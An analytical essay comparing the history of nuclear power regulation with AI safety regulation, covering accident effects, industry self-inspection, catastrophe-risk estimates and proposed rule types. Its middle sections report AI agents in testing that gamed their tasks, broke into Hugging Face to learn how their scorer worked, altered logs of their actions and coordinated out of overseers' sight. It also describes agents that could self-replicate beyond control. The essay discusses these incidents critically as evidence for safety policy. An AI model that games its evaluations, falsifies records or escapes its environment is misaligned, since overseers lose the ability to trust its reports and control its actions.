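Three Mile Island better explains what happened afterwards. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The minimum construction time then rose sharply for plants begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. They suggest that plants begun in those two years were at a stage when new requirements after the accident were especially disruptive, while builders could adapt later plants more easily, though they say the evidence isn't conclusive. They also think the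 accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, apart from the effect of the new rules, because the industry had assured people that such an accident couldn't happen. This may have made a recovery in the 1980s less likely, but utilities had so much spare capacity that they had little reason to order reactors anyway.

The Just Security article reports much larger effects, saying that a statistical analysis associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. Such a comparison attributes the whole decline to accidents unless it also accounts for weak demand, high interest rates and rising costs. Few researchers have tried to separate these causes. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful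 of econometric studies, including a 2012 study by Fuhrmann that concluded that economic development made countries more likely to build reactors.

### An inspectorate run by the utilities

After Three Mile Island, American utilities concluded that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. The industry has a saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) traces the saying to accidents that led to cancelled projects and damaged reputations even when nobody died.

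This gives each operator too little reason to be careful. Suppose a safety measure lowers a plant's yearly chance of a serious accident by 1 in 10,000, and an accident would cost the owner $5 billion. The measure is worth $500,000 a year to the owner. If the accident would also cost other operators $50 billion in closures, delays and lost orders, the measure is worth $5.5 million a year to the industry. An owner who considers only its own losses will reject the measure if it costs $1 million a year, even though the other operators would be better off paying for it themselves.

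The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors operating data, visits plants and shares what each operator learns with the rest. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC relies on INPO to oversee some training programmes, and insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

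INPO may even save its members money. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. No American reactor has melted down since INPO began, but the NRC became stricter at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves.

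INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Others told Camacho that they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. A start-up with no working reactors has less to lose from an industry-wide backlash than a utility that owns ten, but an accident at the start-up could close the utility's plants. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. That reason won't apply to new companies that stay out of INPO.

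### A "Chernobyl moment" for AI

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in Just Security in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the lost-trust explanation to AI. The article argues that a single large disaster, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI's help, could turn the public against AI and lead to "a wave of restrictive regulations that stifle innovation". The United States might then fall behind China and lose benefits such as new drugs.

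The article's proposals are fairly light. The government would keep its AI experts, test the most advanced models with the companies' help, collect reports of AI incidents in one place and plan how to respond to a crisis. The article also warns against "heavy-handed regulations" based on speculative fears, which is consistent with the nuclear argument against overregulation.

These measures would help the government notice a danger, but none would let it stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If a single disaster could cripple the whole industry, as the article argues, it is odd to leave the decision to release a model to each company, which has the same poor incentives as the plant owner above. A possible reply is that companies would hold back after seeing test results, or that legislators would learn from incident reports where they need firmer rules.

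In his October 2026 article for Live Science, Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another", because if one deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take it as permission to do the same. He thinks government regulation remains essential, but asks whether the firms can regulate themselves before they lose their credibility, and he offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint. As a real example of the danger, he cites an AI that hacked an Australian government healthcare website.

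INPO had advantages that an AI version would lack. Its founders mostly had local monopolies, so a utility could explain its mistakes to the others without losing customers to them. AI companies compete directly and guard their methods. The NRC's authority also backed the utilities' effort, and the utilities had just seen what an accident could do. The reactor start-ups' reluctance to join suggests that companies are less willing to join such a body before they have had a scare of their own.

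Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI, made a similar case for binding rules that year in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*. She argues that poor safety engineering led to Chernobyl and Fukushima and destroyed any chance of wide acceptance for nuclear power. She prefers the example of biotechnology, where she thinks strict rules have protected companies from a backlash without stopping them from developing new vaccines quickly. But she also says that people first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb. If that is why they feared reactors, better reactor safety could have only partly reassured them.

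In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building human-level AI without a way to control it would be like generating nuclear power from "uncontained explosions". He added that people board aeroplanes because they trust them, and trust them because governments regulate aviation heavily. In early 2026 he told NDTV about a private conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he didn't name (*"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). The company head thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate.

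The executive and the Just Security article both predict that a disaster would lead to new rules. The article predicts that those rules would be excessive, while the executive apparently expects them to be necessary. Some of the changes after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident were plainly sensible, and others were hard to justify.

### Was the reaction the real mistake?

Three Mile Island did little measurable harm, so one could blame nuclear power's stall on the reaction instead of the accident. If people will abandon a technology over an accident that injured nobody, stricter rules may not save it, because no rules can prevent every such accident. Teaching the public about relative risks, or persuading legislators to keep calm, might then be better.

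But people can learn from an accident even if it hurts nobody. A meltdown so early in the industry's history suggested that the government's 1975 safety study had underestimated the risk. People had good reason to trust the industry less after that, though much less reason to prefer coal. According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, many leading environmental thinkers and organisations of the period openly preferred coal, at least as a temporary "bridge fuel".

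Fear of accidents may have made accidents more likely. Makarin and colleagues report that after Chernobyl, democracies built fewer new reactors and kept old ones running beyond their planned retirement dates, and that these older plants have more accidents.

Strict rules don't reliably win trust either. The AEC intended its 1971 limits on radioactive releases partly to reassure the public, but opposition grew. Russell's example of aviation also supports his case less than it seems to, because airlines kept growing despite many fatal crashes. This suggests that people will tolerate accidents if they value the service enough. Passengers have few good substitutes for a long flight, whereas a household gets the same electricity from a coal plant as from a reactor.

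National rules also can't prevent accidents abroad. No American regulator could have made the Soviet authorities tell Chernobyl's operators about the flaw in their reactor. Strict AI rules in one country likewise wouldn't protect its companies from the public reaction to a disaster caused by a company elsewhere.

Despite these objections, the lost-trust reading points to a benefit that critics of regulation usually leave out: safety rules can prevent the backlash that an accident would cause. Suppose strict rules would stop a country from building 40 reactors, but without them it would have an accident and the backlash would stop just as many. The rules would then be worth having even if they prevented only that accident, because the country would lose the same number of reactors either way. In the inequality for premise 3, *B* should therefore include the harm from any backlash that the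 rules prevent. This addition may be small for the United States, because most of the stall had other causes.

Both accounts treat overreaction by legislators as harmful. Supporters of the nuclear argument want legislators to avoid it by making fewer rules, especially against harms that nobody has yet seen. People who blame lost trust expect legislators to overreact after a disaster whatever anyone advises, so they want to prevent the disaster. Both accounts can be true, since Three Mile Island led to new rules that made reactors more expensive.

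Early rules can be excessive too, because regulators have to write them before they know which failures matter most. This is a good reason to start with precautions that take little money or effort and are useful under almost any theory of the risk. One such precaution would have been to tell the operators at Chernobyl about the flaw in their reactor.

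## Whether the risks of AI resemble the risks of reactors

Premise 4 is partly a claim about danger. Someone who thinks AI accidents would be much larger or more likely than reactor accidents can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in a 2023 reply to Aaronson's post about the anti-nuclear activists.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander agrees that the activists did great harm while trying to prevent it, and he thinks the same is true of the endless reviews of new housing. He would much rather live in a world that invents fuels, refrigerants and medicines, and sometimes suffers for it, than in one that never tries. He considers technology a great bet, but he doesn't think this justifies going ahead with AI, because nobody should stake everything they have on a bet, even a great one.

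He takes this from the Kelly rule, which tells a gambler how much to stake on a favourable bet that repeats. Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet on a coin toss that you win 75 percent of the time, gaining as much as you staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about $7,600 after five rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 24 percent of cases in which you win all five and end up with $32,000. In the other 76 percent, you have nothing left and can't play again.

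The Kelly rule instead maximises the average growth rate of the gambler's money. If *p* is the chance of winning an even-money bet and *f* is the share staked, the growth rate per round is

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For the 75 percent coin, that means staking half. The average after five rounds is then only about $3,050, but the most likely result, four wins and a loss, leaves you with about $2,530, and you never go broke. As *f* approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, so the rule never recommends staking everything unless you are certain to win.

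Alexander argues that most technologies put only part of civilisation at risk, while a technology that could kill everyone risks all of it. If reactors turn out badly, some people die and the rest try something else. He imagines a society that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly. It probably suffers some accidents and ends up rich. A society that tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds survives only if all ten go well, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

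He doesn't conclude that people should never take such a risk, since any new technology has some tiny chance of ending the world. The result depends heavily on his choice of 50-50 odds. If each gamble carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of surviving all ten is 35 percent. It rises to 82 percent at a 2 percent risk, the most that Aaronson said he might accept, to about 90 percent at 1 percent, and to 99 percent at 0.1 percent. The two men may therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about how to bet.

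Estimates of the total risk also depend on what counts as one gamble. There may never be ten technologies like AI, but there could easily be ten more generations of frontier models. If each generation had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 percent.

### Objections to the betting argument

The Kelly rule suits a gambler who bets many times and values each doubling of their money equally. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything every time, accepting near-certain ruin for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Alexander knows this and thinks living that way is absurd. But civilisation may decide about advanced AI only once, and a rule about long-run growth is little help with a single bet. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid any activity with the slightest chance of killing everyone,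 including vaccination. It shows that a loss nobody can recover from is worse than it looks in an average, but it doesn't determine how much risk is too much.

AI development can also be seen as many small bets. A chess program and an early chatbot were two of them, and both succeeded. On this view, a society following the Kelly rule would raise its stakes while it is winning and lower them after a loss. That is a sensible argument for developing AI in steps, as long as people could survive the failure of any one step, and for slowing down when things start to go wrong.

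Refusing to build AI is risky too, because AI might help prevent other disasters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a nuclear war or an engineered disease destroys civilisation this century, and that advanced AI would halve it. Building AI then lowers the total risk from 10 percent to about 7 if AI itself carries a 2 percent risk, but raises it to between 14 and 15 if AI carries a 10 percent risk. This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay, because waiting a year to build AI in this example adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the other risks.

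A harder objection is that the opponents of every technology think the one they oppose is a special case. Aaronson points out that anti-nuclear activists felt sure of this about reactors. People who say AI is different therefore need evidence that wouldn't have supported the same claim about reactors equally well in 1975.

Some of the evidence about AI differs from the evidence about reactors. Even Gofman and Tamplin, with whom most radiation experts disagreed, predicted extra cancers, not the end of humanity. In AI, many of the people building the technology are worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to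 develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The nuclear industry of the 1970s had no comparable movement among its own engineers. Insiders can still be wrong, and some may enjoy believing that their work is momentous.

### How bad the worst accident could be

The damage from a reactor accident has physical limits. A core contains a known amount of radioactive material, which becomes less dangerous as it spreads out and decays. Chernobyl came fairly close to the worst that one reactor can do, since the reactor burned in the open for days. Yet neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima threatened its country's survival.

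Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.) Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". Unlike a melted reactor core, software can be copied, and a capable agent might do the copying itself.

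So far, reactors have had much worse accidents than AI systems, none of which has forced a city to evacuate. Comparing Chernobyl with human extinction sets a disaster that happened against one that people fear, and people also feared worse reactor accidents than have occurred. The possibility of a far larger loss justifies treating AI differently only if that loss is likely enough to take seriously.

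### Noticing a failure and learning from it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. A few days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

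Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

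A reactor accident is usually easier to notice than an AI failure. Neighbours can see a plant being built for years before it runs, and distant instruments detect a large release of radiation. But the difference is one of degree. The Soviet authorities hid a dangerous flaw from Chernobyl's own operators, and nobody can identify the individual cancers that low doses of radiation may cause.

After the attack, OpenAI acted much as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. It published a long technical account, invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what had happened, extended its monitoring and delayed a model. AI companies and governments can learn from accidents of this size by trial and error, as reactor builders did.

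Aaronson's 2023 post relied on this kind of learning. He noted that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001 percent of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that safety advocates would lose the public's attention by crying wolf over rude chatbots. His advice is reasonable if small disasters come before large ones and people respond to them. The first condition seems more likely to hold after the break-ins of 2026, which were small disasters of a worrying kind. But OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue, which makes the second seem less likely. And if the first very large disaster left people unable to correct their mistake, they would have to prevent it using only what they had learned from smaller ones.

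### Systems that work against their operators

The Hugging Face attack was quite unlike a reactor accident because of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with tasks, some of which may have been impossible. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could avoid being caught. Some of them also altered the records of their actions. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up for them.

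When reactor engineers add backups, they rely on the equipment failing independently. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100 emergencies, both will fail in only 1 emergency in 10,000. The calculation doesn't hold when one cause can disable both, as when the tsunami disabled backup generators at Fukushima. With AI, the common cause could be the system itself, searching for a way past every safeguard at once. The system may also have changed the records an inspector relies on, which a faulty pump can't do.

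The incident supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their test, and nothing suggests they wanted to harm anyone or escape human control for good. They were also running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their surroundings, a problem it may be able to fix. Still, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment, meaning the fit between what an AI system does and what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. The agents deceived their overseers to get a good score, and more capable agents could do more damage for equally trivial reasons.

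### How likely a catastrophe is

Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown by studying how often valves, pumps and generators fail and which combinations of failures would melt the core. The industry's operating record then let people check such estimates, including the government's from 1975. People may still disagree about the rate of meltdowns by a factor of ten, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

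There is no accident record from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the available numbers are opinions. The best-known survey polled AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and that the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher numbers. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that the median was 5 percent in three of four versions of the question and 10 percent in the other.

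Several researchers gave higher estimates in 2026. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of the estimates in the table. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives the estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the risk "ridiculously high".

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
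|---|---:|---|
| Median of 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | Extinction, no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

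The estimates are of different things. Williams's estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so it is partly an argument for action. Others avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

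The answers also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times the mean among researchers. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to attend such an event, and they may also be more likely to answer surveys or talk to reporters.

Sceptics of existential risk from AI have better evidence than the headlines suggest. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. The centre concludes that existential threats are not their main worry. This finding is a useful check on surveys that mention extinction in their questions. But the survey measures what researchers worry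 about most, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who sees disinformation every day might name that and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint from critics, who say that speculation about the distant future distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. They may be right about the distraction, but that doesn't make the speculative harm less likely.

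Researchers also disagree about how fast AI could improve. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. It isn't obvious whose judgment to prefer, because company researchers see the newest models first but also have more financial interest in the technology.

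*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a more philosophical doubt from a sceptic named Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of one. This is a fair objection to detailed stories about what such a system would do, but it doesn't support a low estimate of the risk, because it is just as hard to show that something indescribable is safe. The article also quotes Stuart Russell's reply to people who hope the danger will never arrive. In a comparison that assumes the danger is real, he likens them to drivers heading for a cliff who say they are "bound to run out of gas before we get there".

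None of this supports a precise number, but a figure far below 1 percent is hard to defend because it would require great confidence that a large share of the field is wrong about its own subject. Opinion in the field has also moved towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

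### A general test

The disagreement between Alexander and Aaronson fits into a simple test that works for reactors and AI alike. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a catastrophe without a rule and *p*₁ the probability with it. Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *D* the value of the benefits that the rule delays or prevents, including the cost of complying with it. The rule is worth having if

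(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *D*.

This is the inequality for premise 3, reversed. The left side is *B*, the harm that regulation prevents, and the right side corresponds to *s* × *H* + *C*.

For reactors, the harm from an accident (*L*) is large but limited, and the harm from delay (*D*) can easily be larger because coal smoke kills so many people. If Burnett's estimate of the harm from delay was even roughly right, any safety measure that delayed a plant by a month would do more harm to health than it prevented, even if it made meltdowns impossible.

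For AI, the loss could be about 8 billion lives. But *D* could be enormous too, as accelerationists point out. The assumption most generous to them is that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting for a rule that halves the risk of extinction.

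| Risk without the rule | Expected lives saved by halving it | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 billion | 33 years |
| 10% | 400 million | nearly 7 years |
| 5% | 200 million | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1% | 40 million | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 4 million | about 3 weeks |

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, each of these delays becomes ten times as long. The delays would be longer still if we counted future generations, and shorter if we counted AI's other benefits or the harm of falling behind a rival country. President Trump gave this last reason for rejecting a slowdown when he told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

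If the risk is 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey, a delay of a year or two could easily be worth it, but a delay of decades would need a higher estimate of the risk or a lower estimate of AI's benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can reasonably oppose almost any rule that causes a real delay. Both conclusions depend on estimates about AI, which the history of reactors doesn't change.

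*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that care only about themselves. It finds that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough compared with what the state could gain. What matters is how much harm the government believes would result, so a state that doubts the danger will keep racing.

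All of this assumes that the rule lowers the probability. If it doesn't, *p*₀ − *p*₁ is zero, and so is the expected number of lives saved, even with 8 billion at stake. Some nuclear rules failed in this way, such as those that led plants to install thousands of pipe supports, which made maintenance harder. An AI rule would also fail if it produced reports that nobody acted on, or only moved dangerous work to a company or country it didn't cover.

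The Trump administration makes the last of these objections. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said in Axios in September 2026, explaining why the United States couldn't pause either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), one of two theoretical models from November 2026 that estimate the possible outcomes, suggests that a pause by the leading country alone would still reduce the risk. In the model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if the leading countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses and uses the time for safety research, and 6.7 percent if both keep to a two-year pause.

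Those results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the period of very rapid AI progress lasts three years instead of 18 months, the same two-year joint pause leaves a 26 percent risk, and the one-sided pause leaves 49 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that a common rule would greatly reduce the risk, from 75 percent to 5.8 percent under the most pessimistic forecasts and from 25 percent to 3.8 percent under a more cautious one. Both models assume that the danger is real and that safety work succeeds to some degree, so their results can't persuade anyone who doubts either assumption.

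A very large *L* also makes the test easy to abuse. A rule that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and anybody can claim an effect that small for almost any rule, because nobody could check it. The sensible protection is to ask how the rule would prevent a particular kind of failure. The answer is clear for a duty to stop testing AI agents when a monitor reports that they are going where they shouldn't, because OpenAI had such a report in June 2026, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

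## Whether safety rules could stall AI

Premise 4 also depends on how rules affect an industry, because safety rules would repeat the nuclear mistake only if they could stall AI. Nuclear power was unusually easy to stall. Utilities spent money for about ten years before a plant earned any, and they couldn't move a half-built plant if local governments obstructed it. Regulators changed the rules during construction. Customers could get identical electricity from coal. Once construction stopped, the industry lost the people who knew how to build plants.

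AI companies train software models and run them in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. AI and nuclear power are very different on most of these points.

| Condition | Reactors | AI models | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent building before any income | About ten years | Usually under a year | One to three years |
| Tied to one site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local governments can block it | Yes | No | Yes |
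| Rules change during the project | Often, at great cost | Possible, but projects are short | Possible, mostly local rules |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas power | Rival models, older models, human workers | Data centres elsewhere |
| Skills lost if building stops | Yes, over three decades | Only after a long pause | Few, since other builders use most of them |

### Models are hard to stall

By the formula given earlier, interest at 8 percent adds 2 percent to the cost of a model if spending is steady over six months, and 4 percent if it is steady over a year. For a reactor, going from six years to twelve raises the addition from 28 percent to 68 percent. Interest made delay very expensive for utilities, but it adds little to the cost of training a model.

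Delay hurts AI companies in another way, because a model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one, while a reactor's electricity is still useful if it arrives late. If a model would lead the market for a year, a three-month delay could cost the company a quarter of the sales it would have made in that time. A rule that delayed every company equally would do each of them less harm, because none would fall behind the others, but customers would wait longer and foreign companies outside the rule would gain an advantage.

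New rules are also less likely to arrive during an AI training run than during the construction of a reactor. If a regulator adopts one important rule a year, a ten-year reactor project will face about ten of them, while a six-month training run has an even chance of facing one. A developer can often fix a finished model with further training or extra filters, which is easier than chipping out concrete in a reactor. A rule would be expensive if it forced a company to discard a model and train a new one from the beginning.

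Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A two-week stoppage on a reactor site would have left whole crews idle, but an AI company can use its computers for other work during a pause.

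Demand may be the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, when utilities had far more capacity than they needed. By August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had annualized revenue of $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. An industry growing that fast can absorb regulatory costs that would ruin one whose customers have stopped buying. If demand for AI fell sharply, the same rules would do more damage.

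### Data centres are easier to stall

A data centre is much more like a reactor. It stands in one place, costs a great deal before it earns anything, and needs the consent of people who may get few of its benefits. According to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, voters sided with limiting development in 40 of the 41 local measures on data centres decided on November 3, 2026. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres.

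Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Bonatesta counts three, so they seem to classify some measures differently.

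These votes were mostly not about the safety of AI models. Trapnell mentions worries about water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the local grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the economic impact of AI, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution. None of the three mentions fear of losing control of AI. But all three are journalists' accounts, and a survey of voters' reasons would be better evidence.

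There may be an indirect connection. Kahn writes that the public's very negative view of AI has contributed to the opposition to data centres. The investor Gavin Baker blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for encouraging that view by talking about AI's risks. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. People who distrust AI companies for any reason may be more likely to vote against their data centres.

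Even so, a town that bans a data centre over electricity bills will do so whether or not the federal government tests models for dangerous abilities. Weaker rules on model safety wouldn't have changed many of these votes. Anyone who fears that AI will stall as nuclear power did has more reason to worry about zoning than about safety reports.

Local bans are still far from stalling the industry nationally. A company that can't build in one town can look for another, and the new bans mostly stop projects before the company has spent much on construction. Long Island's local officials, by contrast, obstructed Shoreham when it was nearly finished. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres. Bans would threaten the industry much more if whole states passed them, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

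### The rules that exist and the rules people propose

AI safety rules vary a great deal in how much power they give a regulator. The table sorts the main ones by type.

| Type | Example | Status | Can it hold up a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the public | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Passed | Not directly |
| Reports to a regulator | The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use | Not directly |
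| Testing | Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart | Both test models | Only if release depends on the result |
| Outside audit | Commitments that companies made at the White House | Voluntary | Only if release depends on the result |
| Licensing | The agency Altman proposed in 2023 | Not adopted | Yes |
| Prohibition | A treaty against developing frontier AI | Proposed | Yes |

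The two state laws require frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that the leading companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. The European code goes further by requiring a company to write a detailed safety framework and then a separate report on how each model complies with it, and sometimes to send these to the European AI Office.

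American federal law regulates AI much less. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock called frontier AI development in the United States "almost entirely unregulated". Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, have introduced a bill that would set up a federal testing programme, but Winter and Bullock say that nobody has given it a serious chance of passing. In September, AI executives who met at the White House committed to internal controls and outside checks instead of accepting government rules, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

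Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before companies release them and shares results with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute has roughly ten times as much funding. Such testing becomes a form of licensing if a company may not release a model until the model passes.

Measurements of the burden of such rules are hard to find. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the next administration dropped would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Their description leaves out the work of running the tests that the emails would have described, though the companies were running many of those tests anyway.

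The American Action Forum's highest estimate of what regulation costs a nuclear plant was $15.5 million a year. If Anthropic paid that much for each of ten models, the total would be $155 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of its annualized revenue in August. Delaying a new model could cost far more, about $540 million in lost sales per month if the model would raise revenue by 10 percent.

The rules that most resemble reactor licensing are those that make a company wait for permission. The AEC had the power to withhold permission from the beginning, so it could require utilities to satisfy each new safety guide before they built or operated a reactor. A disclosure law such as SB 53 gives officials no such power. Critics can reply that a mild law may lead to a strict one, and point to the way nuclear guides multiplied in the 1970s. But the agency that issued those guides already controlled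 permits. California's legislators would have to pass another law to turn SB 53 into a licensing law.

### Sacks and Amodei on a "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, David Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI adviser, argued against requiring permission for AI. He had accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company persuades the government to adopt rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei answered on the social network X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow down the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with revenue or training costs below a certain level.

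Sacks replied that any agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states and is known for long queues. He predicted that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't accept the same constraints.

Nuclear history offers some support for the first prediction. Construction permit reviews took longer in the late 1960s, when the AEC's caseload outgrew its staff. An agency that dealt only with frontier models would have far fewer cases. If five companies each submitted six models a year, and each review kept one team busy for a month, a year's reviews would take 30 team-months. Three teams could keep up, but two would fall behind by six models every year.

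Waiting times for approval would therefore depend largely on hiring, which governments find difficult. Winter and Bullock note that AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Sacks's worry is reasonable if an understaffed agency must approve every model. It is a weak objection to a law that only requires companies to publish their safety policies, because nobody has to wait for an official to read them.

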